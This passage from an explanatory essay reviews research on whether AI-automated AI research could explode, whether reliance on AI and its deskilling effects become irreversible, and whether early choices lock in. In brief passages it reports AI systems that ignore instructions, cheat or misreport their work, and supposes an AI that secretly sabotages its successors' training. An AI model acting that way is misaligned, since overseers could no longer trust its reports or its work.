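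The estimates of r could also be too high, because compute grew rapidly during the years they cover and some of the apparent software progress may have depended on that growth. Tadepalli cites an experiment by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about a 2.6-fold gain was independent of scale. Tadepalli's estimate of efficiency returns would be about 0.1 if it used only that smaller gain, and 1.36 if it used only the falling cost of running AI models.

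Limits on parallel work are another reason for doubt. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, questions whether past growth rates can show that an explosion will follow. If a discovery takes 100 experiments, each lasting a day and depending on the last, it will take at least 100 days no matter how many researchers work on it. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested these growth models on growth of a few percent a year, not on a workforce that multiplies within months.

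Other omissions could make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as better use of tools. They also measure the value of running more AI researchers, though a few much better ones might achieve more. Counting authors can bias the estimates either way, because it misses ideas from neighbouring fields.

Tadepalli tested how much this uncertainty matters by drawing 200,000 sets of values from the ranges in the published evidence. Capability and efficiency both passed the threshold in 49% of draws. Capability usually passed easily, with a baseline return of 3.45, and efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of draws. When draws were ranked by the speed of efficiency progress, none in the slowest fifth produced an explosion, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

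Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out experiments' need for compute, which could prevent one, and doesn't properly represent AI with better research judgement than any person, which could make one more likely. The more useful finding is that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty in the model, more than learning everything else combined.

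### How much research AI already does

Automation is advancing quickly in the AI companies. Chan and colleagues, who include senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, report that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development by itself, with only broad human supervision. By August the figure was 26%. Anthropic tracked this by sorting the work into 378 kinds of task and weighting them by the staff time they took.

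These percentages don't measure increases in speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. The true figure could be higher because AI can also help with the remaining tasks. Anthropic reports that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI. A July 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* uses that figure and standard economic assumptions to estimate that coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

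Staff surveys give similar results. METR (2026) cites self-reported gains of about twofold in one study and fourfold in another, but advises caution about both. People find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without AI, and controlled experiments are very difficult to run. METR also warns that agents may solve textbook problems well without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that leading companies use.

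Chan and colleagues describe other weaknesses that still force people to step in. AI systems sometimes ignore instructions, cheat, or misreport their work, and there are some tasks they can't do. For example, GPT-6 fails at some debugging problems from OpenAI's research that experienced people can solve in hours or days.

These weaknesses are compatible with the high share of automated code. A company can save a lot of time by delegating programming and routine experiments while people handle the hardest problems. If those problems are the last tasks that AI learns to do, they will determine how fast research advances. But AI is improving rapidly at such problems, and Chan and colleagues also cite a case where AI systems working on their own found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts had.

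Evidence also conflicts on the length of tasks that AI can handle. Tadepalli's estimate for capability relies on METR's finding that this length, or time horizon, has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work is messier than METR's tasks. Inside OpenAI, the length of task that AI could do at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's results had predicted. Slower growth would weaken the case for an explosion, but it might not overturn Tadepalli's result. With the other baseline values unchanged, capability would fall below its threshold only if the doubling time rose to about 15 months.

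### Whether progress has already accelerated

METR also used unusually deep access to Anthropic to investigate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It published the results in November 2026, and the blogger Zvi reports them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that helps to build better AI.) METR estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It judged that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration.

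METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic had the analysis of particular bottlenecks removed from the public version, so outsiders cannot check the part that matters most for forecasting.

OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* puts the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the improvement sped up sharply in 2026.

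A sharp change in this one measure doesn't mean that AI as a whole sped up to the same degree. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. The recent fall looks especially steep because it follows a period when this measure didn't capture most of the improvement. Zvi also reports Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though Zvi doubts this.

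According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI attributes its faster progress mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. METR, in contrast, attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Both attributions could be right, since they concern different companies and measures. But if faster progress depends on buying more chips, it doesn't show that software improvements alone can sustain runaway growth.

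The cause of an acceleration matters because a single important invention can speed up progress without creating a loop that keeps speeding it up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well different curves predicted held-back data, and found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration in three of four measures of AI capability. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer.

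A doubling of speed is strong evidence that AI already contributes substantially to AI research, but it is compatible with values of r both above and below 1. Partial automation can raise the pace once, before a shortage of compute or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas limits further gains. Progress that kept accelerating while a company's chips and research staff stayed fixed would be stronger evidence that r is above 1. No leading company has run this test, because all of them keep adding chips. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains from automation are not yet large enough for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level.

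### What crossing the threshold would decide

Crossing the threshold would affect how fast AI improves and how much time people have to respond. Benefits such as new medical treatments would arrive sooner, and so would dangers. Some protective measures would also speed up, especially in computer security, where AI can find and repair flaws, but others would not keep pace. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI that helps design both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while people still have to make and deliver each dose of a vaccine.

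The threshold doesn't determine what the AI systems will value or who will control them. Two companies could have the same r and accelerate at the same pace even if one's AI reliably follows its instructions and the other's secretly sabotages its successors' training. A fast lead could also help one group concentrate power, but whether other groups could prevent this would depend on more than r. If an explosion led to lock-in, the result would depend heavily on the goals, safeguards and institutions in place when the explosion began.

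An explosion might also stop well short of the most capable AI physically possible. Ord lists several limits that could cause this, including the design of today's chips, the methods used to train models, and the available data. AI has improved fastest in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. An explosion could therefore produce superhuman programmers while the wait for laboratory results still slowed progress in biology. Two explosions that started from different systems could level off at different levels of capability.

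Staying below the threshold does not ensure a safe pace either. Ord considers a world in which automation makes AI research ten times as fast without any further acceleration. Each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate, so twenty years' worth of progress would occur during two years of treaty negotiations.

People can also influence whether AI crosses the threshold. At Tadepalli's baseline estimate, lowering the returns to efficiency by about 6% would prevent a software explosion in the model, however fast capability improved. The uncertainty around that estimate is far larger than 6%, so nobody could know in advance that a limit this small would work. A government that wanted to be confident of preventing an explosion would have to slow efficiency progress by much more and give up more of the benefits.

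## Does reliance on AI become irreversible?

Even without a runaway acceleration in AI research, people could come to depend on AI so heavily that they can't go back to working without it. Accounts of gradual disempowerment assume something like this. A hospital can switch off its AI in an afternoon, but whether its doctors could then manage depends on which skills they still have and how quickly they could regain the rest.

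Park, Kim and Han (2026) model this worry mathematically in *The enrichment paradox*. They conclude that once AI reaches about 85% of human ability, human skill collapses abruptly and, for practical purposes, permanently. Their equations don't support much of that conclusion, but they help show what irreversible reliance would require.

### A model of skill and delegation

The model follows two quantities that range from 0 to 1. H is human skill, with 1 meaning full competence, and D is delegation, the share of tasks that people hand to AI. (Its Greek letters are unrelated to those in earlier models.) Skill changes according to

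dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves, so the term contains 1 − D. They learn faster when they have some skill to build on, and more slowly as they approach mastery. The constant ε, set at 0.01, lets someone with no skill start learning. The second term represents forgetting, which increases with delegation.

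The baseline learning rate α is 0.05 and the forgetting rate β is 0.03. At a skill of 0.8, people who delegate a tenth of their tasks gain 0.0073 per unit of time from practice and lose 0.0024 through disuse, so their skill improves. If they delegate half, they gain 0.0041 and lose 0.012, so their skill declines.

The second equation describes delegation:

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[γ(K − H) + δD]

K is the capability of AI, with 1 meaning the level of a fully skilled person. Delegation grows when K exceeds H, the skill level of people. The term δD represents social pressure, which can make delegation grow even when people are slightly better than the AI. The two equations form a positive feedback loop in which delegation erodes skill, which widens the AI's lead and encourages more delegation.

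When K is below 1, the system has two stable states. In one, people have full skill and delegate nothing, and in the other they have no skill and delegate everything. A population's starting point determines which state it reaches. For example, when K is 0.9 and both γ and δ are at their baseline of 0.5, a population that starts with a skill of 0.99 and 2% of its tasks delegated returns to full skill, while one that starts with a skill of 0.8 and 10% delegated ends up fully dependent.

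As AI improves, the border between the two basins of attraction moves towards the skilled state and reaches it when K = 1. From then on, any population that delegates at all ends up fully dependent, so the tipping point in the equations is 1, not 0.85.

### Where the threshold of 0.85 comes from

The lower figure comes from a simulation of 100 people whose skill and delegation also vary at random. They start with a skill of about 0.8 and delegate about 10% of their tasks. After 200 steps, average skill is still above 0.8 if K is below 0.8, but it is 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.9, and 0.05 at 0.95. Park and colleagues define the threshold as the value of K at which final average skill falls most steeply.

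Park and colleagues explain the gap between 0.85 and 1 as tipping caused by noise. The starting skill level probably also matters. If people begin at 0.8, any AI above that level outperforms them, and delegation starts to grow at once. AI would have to be more capable to outperform a population that began close to full skill. The 0.85 figure therefore applies to this simulated population and isn't a general limit on how capable AI can safely become. It also varies between about 0.82 and 0.92 as the other settings change. One of those settings is AI's scope, the share of tasks it can do, and it doesn't appear in either equation. Park and colleagues set scope at 70% for current AI and 1% for calculators, and they use this difference to explain why calculators did no comparable harm.

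The model's fit to real data can't confirm the threshold either. For each of four fields, Park and colleagues took one measured decline in skill and chose the forgetting rate that reproduced it. In education, a 17% deficit after four sessions with GPT-4 gives a rate of 0.047 per session. One adjustable number can always match one measurement, so the match is not evidence for the model, as they acknowledge. The formula they fitted is also ordinary exponential forgetting, which has no threshold.

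A larger test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the international tests of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three parameters, the model accounts for 94.6% of the variation in scores. But Park and colleagues used each country's internet adoption in place of delegation to AI, and the scores end in the year ChatGPT appeared. They also fitted only the skill equation, and K appears only in the other equation, so the test couldn't have detected a threshold in AI capability. The average score across OECD countries fell from 500 to 472, and 17 of those 28 points of decline came after 2018, a period that includes the pandemic school closures.

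Park and colleagues estimate K by dividing AI scores on four professional and academic tests by expert human scores. GPT-3.5 gets 0.57, GPT-4 gets 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 gets 0.96 in April 2025. If 0.85 is a real threshold, the world passed it years ago. The model could still be right, because skill takes time to decay and test scores overstate how well AI does real work. But the threshold is not much use as a warning if AI crossed it before most people had tried AI. Park and colleagues call it a hypothesis derived from the model, not an established fact.

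### Whether lost skill would return

The paper's most alarming claim is that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. The claim rests on a recovery time of 1/(αε), or about 2,000 units. That would be roughly right if people who had lost all their skill kept learning at their initial rate. In the equation, however, learning speeds up as skill returns, and it is almost twice as fast by the time skill has risen from 0 to 0.01.

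With delegation at zero, the skill equation can be solved exactly. The time needed to get from no skill to half of full skill is

[ln(0.51/0.5) − ln(0.01)] / (1.01α) ≈ 4.6/α

This is about 92 units, not 2,000. Elsewhere, the same paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units, which the equation yields if skill starts at 0.01 instead of 0.

Recovery takes only slightly longer than the loss. Under full delegation, skill takes about 153 time units to fall from 0.99 to 0.01, and with no delegation it takes about 168 to climb back. A society that lost nearly all of a skill in ten years would therefore need about eleven years to regain it.

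In this model, people stay dependent because they keep delegating. Suppose K is 0.9 and a government bans the use of AI for some task after people have lost the skill. If it lifts the ban when skill has recovered to 0.5, and people then delegate 2% of their tasks, AI still outperforms them and they become dependent again. If it waits until skill reaches 0.95, they keep their skill. This is an example of hysteresis. If K is 1 or more, people return to dependence after even a long ban ends.

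Regular practice is a milder measure. According to Park and colleagues, when K is 0.9, requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raises their final skill by 92%, from 0.16 to 0.31, which is still less than a third of full competence. Skill passes one half only when people do 40% of tasks themselves.

Recovery could be slower in practice than the equation implies, because the people who could teach the skill may have retired. It could also fail because nobody will pay for it. Sahoo argues that an institution could in theory rebuild its lost expertise, but that below some level of capacity it would always get more from spending the money on AI. This lack of incentive is a more plausible cause of permanent reliance than an inability to relearn, and it depends on prices and priorities that a government could change.

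Losing a skill may not be a loss overall if people use the time AI saves them to develop another. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills. If AI takes over only the first and people spend all the time they save on the second, their total skill ends up slightly higher, but this benefit disappears once AI is good at both.

### What produces the threshold in other models

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model a wider feedback loop. People produce the data that language models learn from, but better models tempt people to think less, which lowers the quality of that data. They report that human ability, data quality and AI capability all deteriorate once reliance passes a critical level.

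Wu and colleagues' equations don't contain such a tipping point. When reliance is held fixed, the equations are linear, so the system has only one resting state, which is stable at every level of reliance above zero. In the simplest case, human ability settles at (1 − u)/u, where u is reliance. Ability falls from 1 to 0.25 when u rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and it returns to 1 if u returns to 0.5. The threshold they plot is the level of reliance at which data quality changes fastest, and a reversible curve can also have such a point.

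*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that does have a tipping point. In the model, people's ability to reason about new problems and their accumulated knowledge help maintain each other, and AI can strengthen or weaken these links. AI's effect follows an S-shaped curve, so it is small while AI is well below human ability and rises steeply as AI catches up.

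Suppose AI weakens the contribution of reasoning to knowledge. People's knowledge falls, and then their reasoning does too. This raises AI's ability relative to theirs, which moves them further up the S-shaped curve and weakens the contribution again. If the maximum effect is at least 1.23 times the contribution's original strength, the stable state can vanish as AI improves.

Jolakoski and colleagues chose the S-shaped curve and varied the strength of the effect by hand, without using data on people who use AI for either. The same model can also produce improvement or a mixed outcome. In one example, AI directly weakens reasoning but also helps people turn reasoning into knowledge. When this help is weak, reasoning falls by 5.8 points and knowledge by 4.1 on an IQ-like scale. With more help, reasoning falls by 2.1 points while knowledge rises by 3.4, and with still more help, both rise.

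All three models show that reliance on AI could reinforce itself, but they don't provide evidence that it does, because each model's threshold comes from an assumption, a starting point or a definition. Evidence would have to come from people who have used AI and then had to work without it.

### Experiments on people who lose access to AI

Jolakoski and colleagues describe the best-known experiment, which Bastani and colleagues ran with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did about 48% better on mathematics practice problems. In a later exam without AI, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. A third group used a version of GPT-4 designed as a tutor, which, as Park and colleagues explain, gave hints instead of answers. These students gained even more during practice and did not score significantly lower in the exam than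 students who had never had access.

This is strong evidence that how people use AI affects what they learn, but not that it makes them forget. The students were learning new material, and the 17% is a gap between them and classmates who learned more, not a fall from their own earlier level. Park and colleagues nevertheless used this gap to set a forgetting rate. They also say the tutor group "recovered fully", but those were different students, who had no deficit to recover from.

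*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines deskilling as people making worse decisions after AI is removed than they would have made had they never used it. This definition covers both missed learning and lost skill. Testing for it requires a comparison group, because a person's earlier score doesn't show how much they would have improved without AI.

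Two other experiments show why the choice of comparison group matters. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, then alone again. In the last round, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, against 3.86 for those who hadn't. But people chose whether to ask, so the weaker puzzle-solvers may have asked more often. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) assigned access to AI at random and found that removing it caused no harm and that some of the benefit remained. However, the follow-up came immediately and covered the same task, so it provides little evidence about lasting skill.

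Evidence about the loss of existing skills has alarmed doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in the bowel. The AI was on for some days and off for others. The study compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

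*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections: the patients in the two periods differed, the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and two other measures showed no significant decline. The last objection is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop of about a fifth is similar to the main result but too uncertain to count as significant. More reassuringly, doctors found just as many advanced adenomas as before. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, comparing two periods also can't rule out seasonal changes or other trends. The review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill through AI.

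A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), adds the stage that the Polish one lacked. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of using AI. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
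|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither the experienced doctors nor the beginners did significantly worse after using AI than before. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 0.93 times as high as before, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, just below that range, so the Norwegian results are evidence against a loss that large, although the two studies measured slightly different things. The Norwegian results are less informative about beginners, because their last stage came about two years into the study and the ordinary experience they gained by then could have hidden some harm from AI. Three of the seven beginners also did 25 or fewer examinations in that stage.

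Training with AI might even help. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that it improved trainees' later work, but the study included only six doctors.

None of these studies tests whether reliance is irreversible. The Polish doctors never stopped using AI, and the Norwegian doctors showed no loss of skill to recover from. In discussing medical training, *AI as Teammate* (2026) considers lost skill the easiest such harm to repair in principle, because the remedy is to restore the practice that AI displaced. To test this, researchers would need to take AI away from people whose skill had clearly declined, then measure their performance for months alongside that of people who had never used it.

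### Beliefs that feed on themselves

People rely on AI for information as well as for work, and some of that information comes from other users. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that this could trap a whole population in a false belief. Language models learn opinions from people, repeat them to other people, and then learn from the results. (Qiu and colleagues use "lock-in" for a belief that becomes dominant and hard to change, which is narrower than the definition based on long-run uncertainty.)

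In one model, users try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user combines their own noisy measurements with the estimate of a language model, which learns from what users believe. Users treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it contains their own earlier opinions, so they count the same measurements again each time the information passes from them to the AI and back.

The result depends on whether the number of users, multiplied by the weight the AI gives each user and the weight each user gives the AI, is above or below 1. With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81. A measurement then counts 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + ... times, which adds up to about five. Users become overconfident, but their average still approaches the truth because every old measurement counts about the same number of times.

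If both weights are 0.11, the product is 1.21, and a measurement gains weight each time around. The oldest measurements have gone around the most times, so they outweigh all the later ones. The population becomes more and more certain of an answer that depends on chance errors in the earliest measurements.

The condition may not be easy to meet, even though these weights look small. Qiu and colleagues note that people give each voice less weight in a larger group, so adding users doesn't automatically push a population over the threshold. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything that AI learns from sources other than its users.

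Users in the model can escape the trap. Each user keeps a private average of their own measurements, which stays accurate throughout. If users stopped trusting the AI, they would return to this average at once. As in the skill model, the damage lasts only as long as the reliance. Real people might recover more slowly, because they are unlikely to keep such an accurate record of what they knew before they asked the AI.

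Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 AI agents played the users. The agents repeatedly consulted an authority whose only information was the agents' own beliefs. On all four topics, their opinions converged near one extreme. This shows that the feedback loop can occur when beliefs are exchanged in ordinary language, but the agents were copies of one small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, and had no outside evidence to correct them.

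The real-world evidence is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and OpenAI's models, and measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward when new versions arrived, as the hypothesis predicts. But when the researchers followed individual heavy users, only two of six measures showed a significant effect, and they say they don't know what caused the drops. Users may also ask about fewer topics without changing their views on any of them.

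### How a minority can flip a convention

A convention can be harder to reverse than a false belief or the loss of a skill, because each person has a reason to do what everyone else does. If working with AI becomes the expected way to do a job, people might keep doing it for this reason even if most of them would rather not.

Researchers use a naming game to study how conventions change. Players meet in random pairs, each chooses a name for the same thing, and both earn a reward if the names match. Once everyone has settled on one name, the researchers add a committed minority that always uses a different one.

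In a simple version of this model, ordinary players use whichever name most of their last five partners used. In a large population, if 16% of players are committed to the new name, only about 8% of the others are using it at any moment. If 17% are committed, the new name takes over completely, because each player who switches makes others more likely to switch. If players remember only three partners, just over 11% is enough. The committed players can then leave, and everyone else will go on using the new name. In the skill model, by contrast, the change doesn't last once people stop delegating.

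In experiments with people, Centola and colleagues (2018) found that a committed minority of about 25% could overturn a convention. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) cites this result alongside theoretical estimates of 10% to 40%. Estimates from outside the laboratory vary more widely. Some studies suggest 30% to 40% for conventions about gender in corporate leadership, while others report that 0.3% of a population can set off large changes in language or social behaviour. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), later experiments by Andreoni and colleagues showed that measurable features of a group can predict its tipping point. The 25% threshold therefore applies to one kind of group rather than to social change in general.

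Ashery and colleagues ran the game with language models. Their populations usually had 24 agents, each of which remembered its last five encounters and gained 100 points for a match or lost 50 for a mismatch. The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention varied widely. In one population of 48 Llama 3 agents, a single committed agent, or 2%, was enough, while with Llama 2 it took a majority of 67%. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned a convention without any committed agents.

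The number of agents needed to overturn a name depended mainly on whether the agents favoured it. Overturning a favoured name took a large group, while overturning an unfavoured one took few agents or none. These preferences often appeared only after several rounds of play, even when agents tested alone had shown none. Safety tests on a single AI agent could therefore miss how easily a group will change its behaviour.

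*Indirect tipping* (2026) simulated groups of 100 to 10,000 agents and found that the critical share was more predictable in larger groups, where it approached a value that could be calculated in advance. The committed agents' position in the network may also matter. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) describes a way to test this by placing them among the best-connected agents, among the least connected, or at random, and finding the smallest group that succeeds in half of 200 runs.

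These experiments are better evidence for lasting social tipping than anything in the research on skills, but they use names that are equally good, whereas a firm that gives up AI may lose money even if every other firm does the same. A committed minority would therefore have to overcome the cost of working without AI as well as the habit of using it. If AI is cheap and good, that cost could keep people reliant on it long after they had the skills and allies to stop.

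## Do early choices about AI last?

Many people doubt that anything done about AI this decade could still matter thousands of years from now. They expect later wars, inventions and reforms to change whatever today's decisions put in place, until the effects of those decisions wash out. If this wash-out objection is right, early choices about AI may matter enormously to the next few generations but won't determine the long-run outcome.

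### How quickly effects fade

The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, gives the objection a precise form. Suppose campaigners win a law that protects AI systems capable of suffering. Each year there is a fixed chance, r, of a nullifying event, after which the world no longer depends on whether the campaign succeeded. The chance that its effect survives for t years is then e^(−rt). (This r has nothing to do with returns to research effort.)

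A later government might repeal the law. But if the campaign had failed, a later government might have passed the same law anyway, and from then on the early victory would make no difference. Both possibilities count towards r, so if each has a one in 2,000 chance per year, r is one in 1,000.

| Yearly chance of a nullifying event | Effects surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
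| 1 in 100 | 37% | 0.005% | Almost none |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| Either 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, equally likely | 68% | 45% | 18% |

Uncertainty about r weakens the objection, as Tarsney notes. In the last row, the average yearly chance that an effect disappears starts at about one in 200. If it stayed there, fewer than 1% of effects would survive 1,000 years. But 45% are expected to survive, because effects with the higher rate disappear early and nearly all the survivors have the lower one.

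Tarsney assumes a constant rate partly for simplicity and partly to make it as difficult as possible to argue for prioritising the far future. His model also starts a thousand years from now, so it leaves out the period in which people are likely to build advanced AI, when the rate could be much higher or could fall sharply.

Tarsney uses the model to compare spending $1 million on public health in poor countries with spending it on preventing existential catastrophe. If humanity settles space in all directions at a steady speed, the number of stars it has reached grows roughly as the cube of time. Adding up t³e^(−rt) over all future times gives 6/r⁴, so making r ten times smaller can make the total effect 10,000 times larger. With pessimistic values for most other quantities, preventing catastrophe does more good if r is below about one in 7,400 a year. If humanity never leaves the solar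 system, r must be below about one in 83 million a year. Tarsney considers the objection serious but not fatal, though he worries that the case for the far future may then depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

Tarsney also thinks changes to institutions and values probably fade faster than reductions in extinction risk, because later generations can more easily undo them or make the same changes themselves. This matters because most early choices about AI concern institutions and values.

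William MacAskill doubts that extinction is uniquely permanent. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50%, provided that most other mammals survived. If no species did, he thinks there is about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. Together, these figures imply at least a 75% chance that someone would replace us. If the replacements were as good as we are, preventing extinction would be worth about a quarter as much in the long run as it would if no one replaced us. But replacement could be slow. Tarsney thinks the chance of it is no more than one in a million a year, which implies an average wait of at least a million years.

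### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill's main reply to the wash-out objection is that people can slow the rate at which their influence fades. Suppose a new world government can secure its position for ten years. It could use those years to secure itself for another 20, and those 20 to secure itself for another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The government's control could also increase over time, if rulers who at first only kept themselves in office later made particular laws permanent.

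Whether this works depends on how the risk changes from one period to the next. If the government has a 10% chance of losing power in the first period and the chance halves in each later one, the probability that it never loses power is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, or about 0.81. If the chance stays at 10%, the government will certainly lose power eventually. The same is true if the chance falls too slowly. For example, if the chance is 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, the government still loses power eventually because the risks add up without limit, like the waiting times in the plain urn.

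However, the end could be very far off. If the government faces a constant 10% risk per period and every period lasts ten years, it has a 35% chance of surviving for a century. If the first period lasts ten years and each later period is twice as long as the one before, the government has the same 35% chance of surviving ten periods, but they take 10,230 years.

A small risk that no ruler can remove has the opposite effect. Suppose the risk halves each period as before, but each year there is also a one in 100,000 chance that the government's values drift or a natural disaster destroys it. The chance of surviving 100,000 years falls from 81% to 30%, and the chance of surviving a million years is almost zero. So people who disagree about whether anyone could hold power forever might still agree that someone could hold it for longer than recorded history.

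MacAskill's case rests mostly on future technology, such as AI-enforced institutions. According to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, these institutions could pursue fixed values for millions of years. He doesn't measure how the risks to past rulers changed over time. His most striking historical example is the US Constitution, whose liberal values have survived in modified form for about 250 years. He suggests that if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into AI-enforced institutions, the founders will have influenced the very long-run future in a direction they would have liked.

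One old constitution is weak evidence that the risk of failure falls with age, though. If every constitution had a constant 1% chance of failing each year, about 8% would still last 250 years. Even if old constitutions failed less often than new ones, that wouldn't prove that they had become more secure, because fragile constitutions tend to fail early and drop out of the group.

MacAskill also lists rulers who tried to entrench an ideology, with mixed results. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass, but a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and executed Catholics. In the crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect, crusaders killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. It may be easier to destroy a movement permanently than to make one's own beliefs last.

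Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* applies the idea of escape velocity to giving humanity time to think, a goal MacAskill favours. The leading country might pause frontier AI development for a month, which is much easier to arrange than a pause of several decades. At the end of the month, its leaders might decide they needed another, and later several more.

But a pause may get harder to extend the longer it lasts. A country that pauses gives its rivals time to catch up, whereas a ruler can use each period in power to weaken rivals. If the chance of ending the pause is 10% in the first month and doubles every month after that, the pause will end by the fifth month.

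### Keyboards and railway gauges

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), by the economist Paul David, gives the best-known historical example of technological lock-in. Typewriter makers adopted the QWERTY layout in the 1870s, partly to stop the machine's metal arms from jamming. Typists learned it because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout. The layout stayed even after later machines no longer jammed. David thought the keyboard August Dvorak patented in 1936 was better, citing US Navy experiments in which faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

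Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) that the evidence for Dvorak's keyboard was poor. They criticised the design of the Navy experiments and suspected that Dvorak had been involved in them. A US government test in 1956 had found no advantage in retraining. They also argued that inferior technologies rarely persist once switching is profitable. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, any employer could have profited from it without waiting for anyone else to switch.

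This reply is convincing about keyboards. Most people can now change their computer's layout in its settings, and very few do, which suggests they would gain little. But if two layouts are about equally good, early events may still decide which one everybody uses, and nobody then has much reason to switch.

Switching is harder when many people have to do it together. If only one railway changes its track width, or gauge, it can no longer exchange trains with its neighbours. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička describes how political events decided which gauge became standard. In Britain, Parliament ended a "gauge war" between railway companies with the Gauge Act of 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped the same gauge replace more than twenty incompatible ones. The American case also shows that a large enough event can break up an arrangement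 that no single company could have changed.

Liebowitz and Margolis's argument works when the people who would gain from a switch can make it. A firm can replace its keyboards, but people living under a dictatorship usually can't replace their government. The argument is therefore a good reason to expect customers to abandon a bad AI product, but a much weaker reason to expect an AI-enforced regime to fall just because its citizens would be better off without it.

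### The traces of distant events

Economists have tried to measure how long the effects of political decisions last. In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) studied a system of forced labour that supplied mines in Peru and Bolivia between 1573 and 1812. Only some districts had to send workers. As MIT News explains, Dell chose an area where these districts and their exempt neighbours grew the same crops and had the same ethnic composition. Almost two centuries after the system ended, household consumption was about 25% lower in the districts that had sent workers, and the share of children with stunted growth was about six percentage points higher. Dell traced the effect through land ownership and public services.

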